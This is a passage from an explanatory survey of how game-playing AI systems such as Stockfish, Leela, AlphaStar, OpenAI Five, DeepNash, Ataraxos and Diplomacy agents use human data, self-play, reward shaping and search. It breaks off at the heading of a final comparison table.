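*Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela by 35 wins to 18, with 47 draws, and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that it won again by 36 to 21, with 43 draws. Leela lost one Season 28 game by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. In 2026 Leela missed the final, which ended a long run of finals between the two, and Stockfish beat Reckless instead. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title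 defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as Stockfish's twelfth title in a row.

Leela has done better in TCEC's shorter events. It beat Stockfish in the final of the eleventh TCEC Cup and won two Swiss tournaments with about 40 entrants each. In 2020, a few months before Stockfish adopted a neural network, Leela also beat it 106 to 94 in a 200-game match (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, 2020).

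Stockfish scored 57.5% in Season 28, coincidentally the same as AlphaZero's score against it in 2018. By Season 28, Stockfish's evaluation had learned from Leela's, so the reversal was not a victory for hand-written chess knowledge. The programs still differ mostly in their search and network size. They also run on different hardware, so no score measures their relative strength at equal compute.

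### Whether the savings lasted

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is the clearest case of built-in knowledge losing its value. Using it alongside the neural network added about 20 Elo in 2020 but only 2 in 2023, after the network had improved and the training data had grown enormously. It did the same job as the network, faster but less accurately, so each improvement to the network left fewer positions where it was useful.

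Inputs and network structure have held up better so far, perhaps because they make the network's work easier instead of competing with it. KataGo's extra targets save compute only in training, while Stockfish's threat inputs and Leela's attention bias also save it each time the program evaluates a position during a game, when the clock limits compute regardless of how much went into training. That could explain why Stockfish's programmers were still adding inputs in 2026, although only a full-scale ablation would settle it.

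### The checklist for the three programs

| | KataGo (2019) | Stockfish 19 | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | yes | yes | yes |
| Input features | stones and recent moves, plus liberties, ladders and safe areas | piece locations, plus threats and pawn pairs | pieces over the last eight positions, castling rights, repetitions |
| Network structure | convolutional residual network with global pooling | small network with a first layer that updates move by move | transformer with one token per square and geometric attention bias |
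| Search procedure | MCTS with forced simulations | alpha-beta with many hand-written pruning rules | MCTS |
| Human game records | none | none reported for the network; openings from human games for testing changes | none |
| Rewards and training opponents | win or loss, a small bonus for score, extra ownership and score targets; itself | no self-play of its own; the network learns from Leela's evaluations | win, draw or loss; itself, with the newest networks learning from stored self-play games |

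## AlphaStar: why StarCraft II needed human games

KataGo and Leela, like AlphaZero, learned board games without any human game records. DeepMind did not get that to work for StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and send armies to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games and kept using them for the rest of its training. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues.

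### Where the game differs from Go

In StarCraft II, unlike Go, much of the position is hidden, so players have to send scouts and remember what the scouts found.

AlphaStar also has many more possible actions, about 10^26 at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. Most of that number comes from choosing which units to command, because a player with 60 units can pick any of 2^60 groups, or about 10^18. AlphaStar can aim an order at any point on a 256 × 256 grid, which multiplies the figure by 65,536, and a few hundred types of order bring the total to roughly 10^25.

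A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, so an early decision about the economy may not cause problems until many minutes later. Strategies can also beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack might beat a player who spends everything on the economy, a careful defence might beat the early attack, and the economic player might outgrow the careful defender.

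These differences also rule out the search that AlphaGo Zero learned from. Much of the position is hidden and AlphaStar has no reliable model of where each action leads, so it does not search, in training or in play. It plays the action its policy picks. AlphaGo Zero used the visit counts from its search to correct its policy move by move. AlphaStar has no equivalent, and its main training signal is whether it eventually won.

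### How AlphaStar chooses an action

AlphaStar's network receives a list of up to 512 units with properties such as position and health, along with a coarse map. A transformer compares the units with one another. An LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next, helps keep track of things that have gone out of sight. The network then chooses in turn the type of action, how long to wait before looking again, which units act, and where they aim. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the network doesn't have to score 10^26 options at once.

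One part of this structure, called "scatter connections", places the information about each unit at its location on the map. In agents trained only by imitation, scatter connections raised the win rate against the Elite bot, the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, from 71% to 87%.

DeepMind also trained the value function on both the opponent's information and the agent's own. Against a fixed set of opponents, an agent trained this way won 82% of its games, compared with 22% when the value function received only the agent's own information. AlphaStar does not need the value function to play, so it could not see through the fog of war in a real match.

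### Why random play gets stuck

Standard reinforcement learning had failed at the full game before AlphaStar. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced a programming interface for researchers, reports that its baseline programs could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) illustrates the difficulty with a policy that has learned to build ground units and fight well with them. If it builds air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. It would learn that air units are good only if it built them and used them skilfully in the same game, which takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps.

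Building requirements make exploration even harder. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain in *TStarBot-X* that a Zerg player must build a Lair and then a Hydralisk Den before producing the unit called a Hydralisk. People read this in the instructions, but an agent has to discover it by trial and error. If a useful attack takes ten particular choices in order and a random policy makes each with probability 0.1, the policy would complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts, and it would gain nothing from the resources spent on attempts that stopped halfway.

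Go also has moves that are hard to find, but an odd move in Go takes one turn, and AlphaGo Zero's search could try it thousands of times without playing it in the game.

### Three uses of human games

AlphaStar used human games in three ways.

1. Imitation. DeepMind trained one policy per race to predict the actions in replays by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. It then trained the policies further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200, which raised the win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss against Protoss. All later agents started from these policies.
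2. A penalty for departing from the imitator. During reinforcement learning, the agent pays a cost that grows as its action probabilities move away from the imitator's. The cost is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. It discourages the agent from dropping a human strategy just because its first attempts at it lost.
3. Rewards for following a human plan. From each replay DeepMind extracted a summary called z, which holds the first 20 buildings and units the player made and a record of everything that appeared later. In training, the program often draws a z from a human game and rewards the agent for matching it.

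The reward for the opening depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. In an invented example, the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, a Cybernetics Core and a Stargate, the building that makes air units. The agent built a Pylon, a Gateway, a Forge and a Cybernetics Core. The distance is two, because the agent added a Forge and left out the Stargate. The reward therefore gives the agent a reason to build a Stargate long before air units help it win. Each reward of this kind is switched on only a quarter of the time. The agents that played people online chose their own strategies without a z.

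Vinyals and colleagues present their methods as general but concede that choosing what goes into z took knowledge of StarCraft. The choice depended on knowing that the order of early buildings largely defines a strategy.

### The test without human games

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human games contributed by adding them one at a time. The ratings for the built-in bots come from a neighbouring chart on the same scale, where a bot that never acts is rated 0.

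| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation, reinforcement learning, penalty and z | 1,540 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning and penalty | 1,400 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |

Human games made a very large difference in StarCraft II. The agent trained without human data finished below the easiest built-in bot. This experiment compares training by play with and without human games in otherwise similar conditions, which is close to the clean test missing from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

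The table also shows, unexpectedly, that most of that difference came from the penalty, which added 380 points, and z, which added another 140. Reinforcement learning after imitation gained only 84. In AlphaGo, self-play had improved the imitation policy by at least 240 points with no penalty. Starting from imitation was apparently not enough in StarCraft II, probably because the agent soon lost the variety it had copied.

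The setup was much simpler than AlphaStar's full training, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, no exploiter agents (explained below) and a limit of 10 billion steps. A full run processes about 190 billion steps (50,000 a second for 44 days) and uses each piece of data twice, so these runs were between a twentieth and a tenth as long, depending on whether reused data is counted. A longer run from scratch might have got further. The test opponents had also all learned from human games, and a weak agent loses to them nearly every time, which makes its rating uncertain.

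The gaps between the agents' ratings are also harder to interpret than their order. The paper's formula for converting ratings into win rates has e where the usual Elo formula has 10, and the paper then approximates it with a third curve. A 400-point lead means winning 73%, 84% or 91% of games, depending on which of the three applies.

### League training

The cycles between strategies cause a separate problem. A program that practises only against its latest version can switch from early attacks to defence to building its economy and back to early attacks, making no overall progress even though each version beats the one before.

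An older remedy, fictitious self-play, has the agent practise equally against all its earlier versions. That prevents the cycling, but the agent wastes many games on opponents it always beats. AlphaStar's league keeps a growing pool of frozen copies and picks opponents by how much trouble they cause. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets the weight

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

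and its share of the games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates the games on harder opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents in the pool:

| Agent's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% |

Fictitious self-play would give each opponent a third of the games. Vinyals and colleagues chose their rule instead because an agent trained for its average win rate could ignore a rare strategy that always beats it, which a human opponent could then use. But a beginner learns little from opponents that easily beat it, so for struggling agents the league uses the weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. In the example, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%.

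The league trains three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones meant to play people. They spend 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against the whole pool. The remaining 15% go to earlier main agents that they can no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents and play only against them and their earlier versions. When one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the pool and the exploiter starts again from the imitation policy.
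- League exploiters play against the whole pool and look for a strategy that nobody in it can handle. After joining the pool, they have a 25% chance of starting again from the imitation policy.

Every restart brings the exploiters back to human play, so the human games also supply the main agents with fresh opponents.

DeepMind trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Each agent used 32 TPUs for 44 days, and the pool grew to almost 900 players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with win rates of at least 70% that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. This suggests that the main agents' progress was mostly real.

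In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824. These gains were useful but much smaller than the gain from human data. Plain self-play rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and the weighted pool, but it forgot more. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Such a weakness barely affects an ordinary rating, but an opponent who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

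### The ratings

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts against players who had agreed to take part.

| MMR | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 |
| After 44 days in the league | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 |

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. Agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of those players. League training added about 2,350 points on average, although the ablation suggests that training by play would have achieved almost nothing without the human games.

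A Grandmaster rating does not mean that a player can beat the best professionals. The professional player Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, was rated 6,336 at the time, and by Battle.net's formula the Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against him. The final rating for each race is also based on only 30 games, added to earlier results. Opponents did not know whom they were playing and rarely had the chance to study the program, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

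### The dispute over speed and the camera

An earlier version of AlphaStar, with fewer restrictions, had become famous months before. In January, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that the program had beaten two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The games took place in December 2018 on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, although TLO normally plays Zerg.

The main complaint concerned the control of units in battle. A human player has to move a camera to see different parts of the map, while AlphaStar read the properties of every visible unit across the map at once. DeepMind defended the program's speed by reporting that it averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than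 either player's. Bursts matter more than averages in a fight because a few seconds of precise control can save an army.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won the matches through better decisions, not through speed or its interface. As evidence, it cited a new version that had to move a camera and came close to the old one on internal ratings. MaNa then beat a prototype of that version in a live exhibition game. The loss weakened DeepMind's evidence. But the prototype had trained for only seven days, and one game proves little, so the loss does not show that AlphaStar won the earlier matches because it did not have to move a camera.

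Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, report a defence of the program's precision. If the research aims at methods for real-world problems, an agent that exploits its own advantages is doing what it should. Their own view is that no comparison between a person and a program at a game can be completely fair. This is a reason to state the conditions of each match, and DeepMind changed them considerably for the Battle.net games:

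- AlphaStar sees through a camera-like window and has to move it. Outside the window it gets only limited information about enemy units.
- It can make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds.
- It reacts about 110 milliseconds after an observation, and waits 370 milliseconds on average between observations.

Under these limits AlphaStar averaged 200 actions per minute as Terran, 205 as Protoss and 259 as Zerg, fewer than its human opponents in each case. It still had some advantages, as it could select its own units anywhere on the map and read enemy armour upgrades that people have to infer. TLO said the limited version "feels very fair", though he had joined the project and is a co-author of the paper.

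The camera limit lowered the imitation agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 96% to 87%. Lowering the cap on actions made AlphaStar much weaker, but raising it also made it weaker, possibly because the agent then focused on fine control of units instead of varied strategies. According to DeepMind, AlphaStar's action rate was low partly because it had learned by imitating human games. Vinyals and colleagues think this also kept the agent from using the extra abilities its interface still allowed.

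### Later programs with fewer human games

AlphaStar's 971,000 replays were probably far more than it needed. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a Terran program by imitation on sets of 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three versions peaked at just over 70% wins against the Elite bot. Player skill mattered more than the number of replays, since training on about 17,000 games by stronger players gave around 85%. The largest set improved results only when the training batches were also larger. After league training with a sixteenth as many simultaneous games per agent as AlphaStar, SCC beat two top professionals 2–0 each, under conditions like those of AlphaStar's first matches. Wang and colleagues still considered human games essential, because their variety is extremely hard to discover when learning from scratch.

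At Tencent, Han and colleagues tried to rebuild AlphaStar's league for Zerg, processing training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Although the main agent had first learned to imitate human play, in several runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks. The team restored variety by starting some exploiters from imitators trained on particular human strategies, and by adding hand-written rules, such as which unit counters which. They describe these additions as necessary at this scale. The finished program used 309,571 replays and beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. SCC managed without hand-written rules, so the rules were probably one remedy among several, though SCC played a different race with a different network.

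*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports an agent that learned only from recorded human games, without playing any of its own during training. It beat AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent 90% of the time, so the earlier agent had not learned everything that human games can teach.

Other researchers did without full-scale imitation but gave their agents other help. *TStarBots* (2018) had already beaten cheating built-in opponents by learning to choose among ready-made sequences of actions. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, used a similar method on a single machine with four GPUs and a network of about 50,000 weights. Their agent won 94% to 97% of its games against the built-in opponent's three cheating levels. They criticise AlphaStar for using too much human knowledge, but they used a program to extract their own action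 sequences from expert games, and they restricted the units and the map. Their reinforcement learning started from scratch only in that it did not begin with an imitation policy.

The best evidence that human games are not the only way to overcome poor exploration comes from a simpler game, Generals.io. Two players expand armies over a grid, with most of the map hidden, and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights by plain self-play, with no league and a reward only for winning. Random play hardly ever captures a base at normal distances, so the researchers started the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent got better at beating a random opponent. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest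 human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier Generals.io agent, partly by the same researchers, used expert replays and extra rewards but only reached the top 25.

The method may not carry over to StarCraft II. Generals.io has at most about 4,800 possible actions per turn and no chain of buildings to discover, and its simulator runs at over 40 million frames a second. Moving two bases closer together in StarCraft II would make early wins easier to find, but the agent might learn only early attacks. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, is a larger-scale example of learning without human games.

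Two experiments from September 2026 used language models. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents received the game's raw interface and an empty file, and wrote programs that then played without the model's help. In three sessions, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest cheating built-in opponent. Programs by Anthropic's Fable 5 won none at that level. In *JEV-Star* (2026), GPT-6 planned during the game, and the system won both of its matches against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat.

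Neither system trained on StarCraft II replays, but both still draw on human knowledge, because language models learn from text that people wrote, which almost certainly includes guides to the game. Neither experiment included human opponents, and the built-in bots are weak by comparison. AlphaStar's imitation agent, rated about 3,600, beat the Elite bot 96% of the time. Among these StarCraft II programs, all those that beat professionals or reached Grandmaster learned from human replays.

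### AlphaStar's checklist

The Generals.io agent makes a useful comparison, because it faced some of the same difficulties without human games.

| | AlphaStar (Battle.net version) | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | the real game, for training matches only | a fast copy of the game, for training matches only |
| Input features | list of units and their properties, coarse map, camera window | 38 planes showing the visible map and some memory; history of the opponent's total army and land |
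| Network structure | transformer for units, LSTM for memory, a chain of smaller action choices; 139 million weights | transformer; 15 million weights |
| Search procedure | none | none |
| Human game records | 971,000 replays, for imitation, the penalty and z | none |
| Rewards and training opponents | win, draw or loss, plus rewards for following a human plan; a league with exploiters | win or loss; the current version of itself, with bases that start close together |

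## Dota 2, Stratego and Diplomacy: other answers to the same difficulty

AlphaStar's agent trained without human data ended up weaker than the easiest built-in bot. That could mean that long games with hidden information need human records, or only that AlphaStar's way of exploring needed them. Straka and colleagues report that the Generals.io agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, which suggests that exploration was the problem. But Generals.io is a much smaller game than StarCraft II. Dota 2 and Stratego are harder tests. Diplomacy raises a separate problem, because self-play can find strong strategies that fail when the other players are people.

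### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's main building. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, choosing each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. It used no search. A separate copy of the same network controlled each hero. The network had 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM.

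*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that trained by self-play for ten months, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Without the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, which count as wins, the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The public games were a tougher test than AlphaStar's anonymous games in one respect, since the players knew they faced a program and could come back to look for weaknesses.

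OpenAI Five used almost no human game data. The one exception was in training, when the program sometimes bought a random extra item, chosen from those people usually buy for the hero.

### How the knowledge moved into rewards and scripts

OpenAI's team wrote a detailed reward function at the start of the project, relying on what its members knew about Dota 2. These are some of its entries:

| Event | Reward |
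|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Each unit of gold earned | 0.006 |
| The hero dies | −1 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 |

A hero that earns 1,000 gold in the opening minutes collects 6 points, more than the 5 for winning. To limit this, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so the same gold at minute 20 is worth 6 × 0.36 = 2.16 points. It also subtracts the average reward of the opposing heroes, so earning gold brings a net reward only when the other side earns less. The agent learns within seconds that gold is useful, instead of inferring it from a result thousands of decisions later.

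The programmers also wrote fixed rules for the order in which heroes improve their abilities, and for buying items, choosing which to keep at hand and steering the courier that delivers them. They first gave the network control of a few actions and added more over time. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never found the rare situations where it helped. AlphaStar's designers worried that their agent would give up on air units in the same way.

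OpenAI Five's training games also began with random changes to each hero's level, gold and armour. At one stage all five heroes kept moving around together, so OpenAI assigned each hero to certain parts of the map and penalised it for leaving. A later ablation showed that these assignments had made little difference.

| Difficulty | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a long sequence of purchases | rewards for following a human build order | a script |
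| Learning from a result that comes very late | imitation of human games first | rewards for gold, kills and buildings |
| Keeping play varied | human strategies, exploiters | random starts, heroes and items |
| Forgetting how to beat old strategies | a league | 20% of games against older versions |

So the Dota 2 program is weaker evidence that human knowledge is unnecessary than its training without human games suggests. The script made the choice most like a StarCraft II build order. The program also played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, without the items that let a player control several units at once.

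An ablation showed that the detailed rewards were not essential for getting started. In a small run with a reward only for the result, the agent learned much more slowly but still reached 155 on OpenAI's rating scale, where random play is 0, a hand-written bot is about 105 and the version that beat OG is 254. A difference of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The run doesn't show whether the simple reward could have produced a champion at full scale, or what would have happened without the scripts, which stayed in place.

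OpenAI's choices also improved during the project. The team changed the network or the game more than twenty times while training continued, then trained a second program from scratch with the final settings. The second program used a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the first.

### Stratego and the problem of cycles

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the weaker one usually comes off the board. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Poker programs plan by tracking every hand the opponent might hold, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements to track this way.

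Hidden information also makes self-play cycle through the same strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. If the first player mostly shows heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, and so on. The solution is for both to show heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player at equilibrium cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

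Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stop the circling in DeepMind's program DeepNash by changing the rewards. For an action a, a player receives

r(a) − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

plus the matching term for the opponent with its sign reversed. Here π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.2, playing an action twice as often as the reference does costs 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. Under these rewards learning settles at one point. That point becomes the new reference and learning starts again. Perolat and colleagues begin matching pennies with a reference of 99.9% heads for both players and give the result of the first round. The later rows follow from the same formula.

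| | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reference at the start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

AlphaStar's training also penalized departures from a reference policy, but that policy imitated people. DeepNash uses its own earlier policy as the reference, so the same kind of penalty can keep training stable without human games. Perolat and colleagues describe AlphaStar's expert data and OpenAI Five's shaped rewards as "helpful tricks" that are hard to tune and do not carry over easily to new games.

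DeepNash did not search during games, though its designers added a filter that removed very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result overstates its strength because most strong players had left Gravon by then and the opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the top players who faced it won. Although Sokota and colleagues built a competing program, the championship record supports their argument.

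### Ataraxos

Their program, Ataraxos, also started from random play and learned without human games. During training, a penalty keeps its policy for moving pieces near a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty and the size of the network's updates both start large and shrink together. If the updates are too large for the penalty, play begins to cycle. If the penalty fades too fast, the policy becomes predictable, stops improving and is often easy to exploit.

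Ataraxos can also look ahead, which DeepNash could not. After training, a separate belief network learned from self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It names them one at a time, and each guess takes the earlier ones into account, so once it has placed the opponent's only Marshal it can rule out another. Before each move the program does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to draw many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
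2. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from those arrangements for up to 40 moves, with its own policy on both sides.
3. It averages the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches.
4. It adjusts the policy towards the moves that did well, then picks a move at random according to the adjusted policy.

In the last step, each move's new probability is roughly proportional to

π(a) · e^(Q(a) / 0.02)

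where π(a) is the network's probability and Q(a) the average from the search. (A weaker pull towards random play also applies.) Suppose the network would attack with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.7, and the search values these at 0.12 and 0.10. The difference multiplies the odds of attacking by e, from 0.43 to 1.16, and the probability of attacking rises to 54%. A program that simply took the higher value would always attack.

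Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 when it was pulled towards the network's own policy. Without that pull, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. Replacing the belief network with guesses that assume random play gave 2,148, so learned guesses were probably worth about 70 points, although the error ranges overlap slightly.

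The belief network assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Yet the program beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for a weakness and earned a bonus for each win or draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* makes all 20 games public. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against the program. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. Gabriele Farina, its senior author, told MIT News that techniques developed for poker could not have scaled to Stratego (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

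The main training run took 163 million games and one week on 16 GPUs. Together with training the belief network, it would cost under $8,000 at 2025 prices, not counting earlier experiments. Sokota and colleagues put DeepNash's run at 5.5 billion games and a cost of $3 million to $4.5 million.

Ataraxos still received a lot of knowledge about Stratego. Its network reads 487 input planes, against DeepNash's 82. They mark which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, which declined a chance to attack, and how each captured piece was lost. Twelve planes give the probability that each enemy piece is of each type if the opponent had set up and moved at random. Sokota and colleagues found that networks that learned to interpret the move history themselves guessed hidden pieces much better with the same amount of computation, but they saw no such gain in self-play training. They also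 trained with a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the 200 in the match rules, and this produced a stronger program. Their main ablations remove parts of the training method without changing the inputs, so some of the advantage over DeepNash may come from the extra planes.

### Diplomacy, where self-play finds the wrong conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and nobody gets far without help from a neighbour. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

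The equilibrium guarantee that protects a Stratego program does not apply to Diplomacy, which has seven players. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road show why. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A program that trains only with copies of itself will settle on one side and never crash in training. If it settled on left, it will crash when it meets people who keep right. More self-play would not help, because the program already plays perfectly with copies of itself.

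Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then refined it by self-play. Self-play improved its results among other self-play agents but worsened them among agents that imitated people. DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned without any human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where the equilibrium guarantee holds, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with any agent but itself. Poor exploration does not explain this, because DORA had explored well enough to become strong.

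The same paper tests partial remedies. In one variant, a fixed network trained on human games proposed the moves to consider while the rest of the system learned by self-play. This variant did better against human-like agents. Stopping training early also helped. When the proposing network also learned from self-play, the agent drifted away from human conventions.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. The formula has the same form as in Ataraxos's search, with the human policy h in place of the program's own:

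π(a) ∝ h(a) · e^(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose order A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and the orders' values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62. With λ = 0.1, the program plays A 35% of the time, B 63% and C 2%. It shifts towards B but still rarely plays C, because a gain of 0.02 over B does not justify an order that other players would probably misread. With λ = 0.01 it would play C 16% of the time, and with no penalty it would always play C.

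The 2022 paper describes an earlier test of this idea, in which the method predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much more strongly. The 2022 agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, and two versions ranked first and third on an Elo-style rating.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Diplomacy research needed large archives of human games. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data is enough in simulated driving. The researchers trained a small policy on 20 billion steps of self-play, equal to about 63 years of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty kept the policy close to a second one that imitated human drivers, and the researchers varied how much human driving the second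 policy was trained on. They tested the self-play policy by having it drive one car while every other road user repeated a recorded human path.

| Human driving data | Collisions at fault | All collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
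| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |
| 52 days, mainly imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.654 |

The score is the share of drives that reach the destination without a collision or leaving the road. Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but did not change the score, because the car left the road more often. So the data mainly changed how the policy treated other road users. Collisions also became milder, and the share above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy left larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 steps per drive instead of 38.

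The recorded cars cannot brake or swerve, so the test may be harsher on pushy driving than real traffic would be. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how well the results carry over to real roads. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate of the human-anchored policies rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

A system can also learn conventions without human records. An earlier driving system, GIGAFLOW, learned to drive naturally and cautiously through nine separately tuned reward terms and varied training conditions. As in Dota 2, the designers supplied human knowledge through the rewards instead of the data.

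### Finding strategies and fitting in

Human data served two purposes in these results. It helped the StarCraft II program find workable strategies at all, while the Diplomacy and driving programs learned from it which of several workable strategies people use.

Designers can replace the help that human games give an agent in finding strategies. OpenAI did it with rewards and scripts, the Generals.io team by starting the bases close together, and Sokota and colleagues with a better-controlled learning rule and many hand-made inputs. All of these took some design work, and Ataraxos shows that the computing needed can be small. None of these teams trained on StarCraft II, though, and Stratego has no chain of buildings to discover. AlphaStar's ablation therefore shows that its method needed human games, but not that every method for StarCraft II would.

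Fitting in is different, because conventions depend on people and not on the rules. A program can only guess at a convention unless it learns it through records, rewards or some other channel. How much this matters depends on the game. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University worked on both Ataraxos and the driving study, and the difference between their designs reflects the problems they address. Unfamiliar play is an advantage against a single opponent in Stratego, but on a road it causes accidents.

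### The checklist for the four self-play systems

| | OpenAI Five | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Driving policy |
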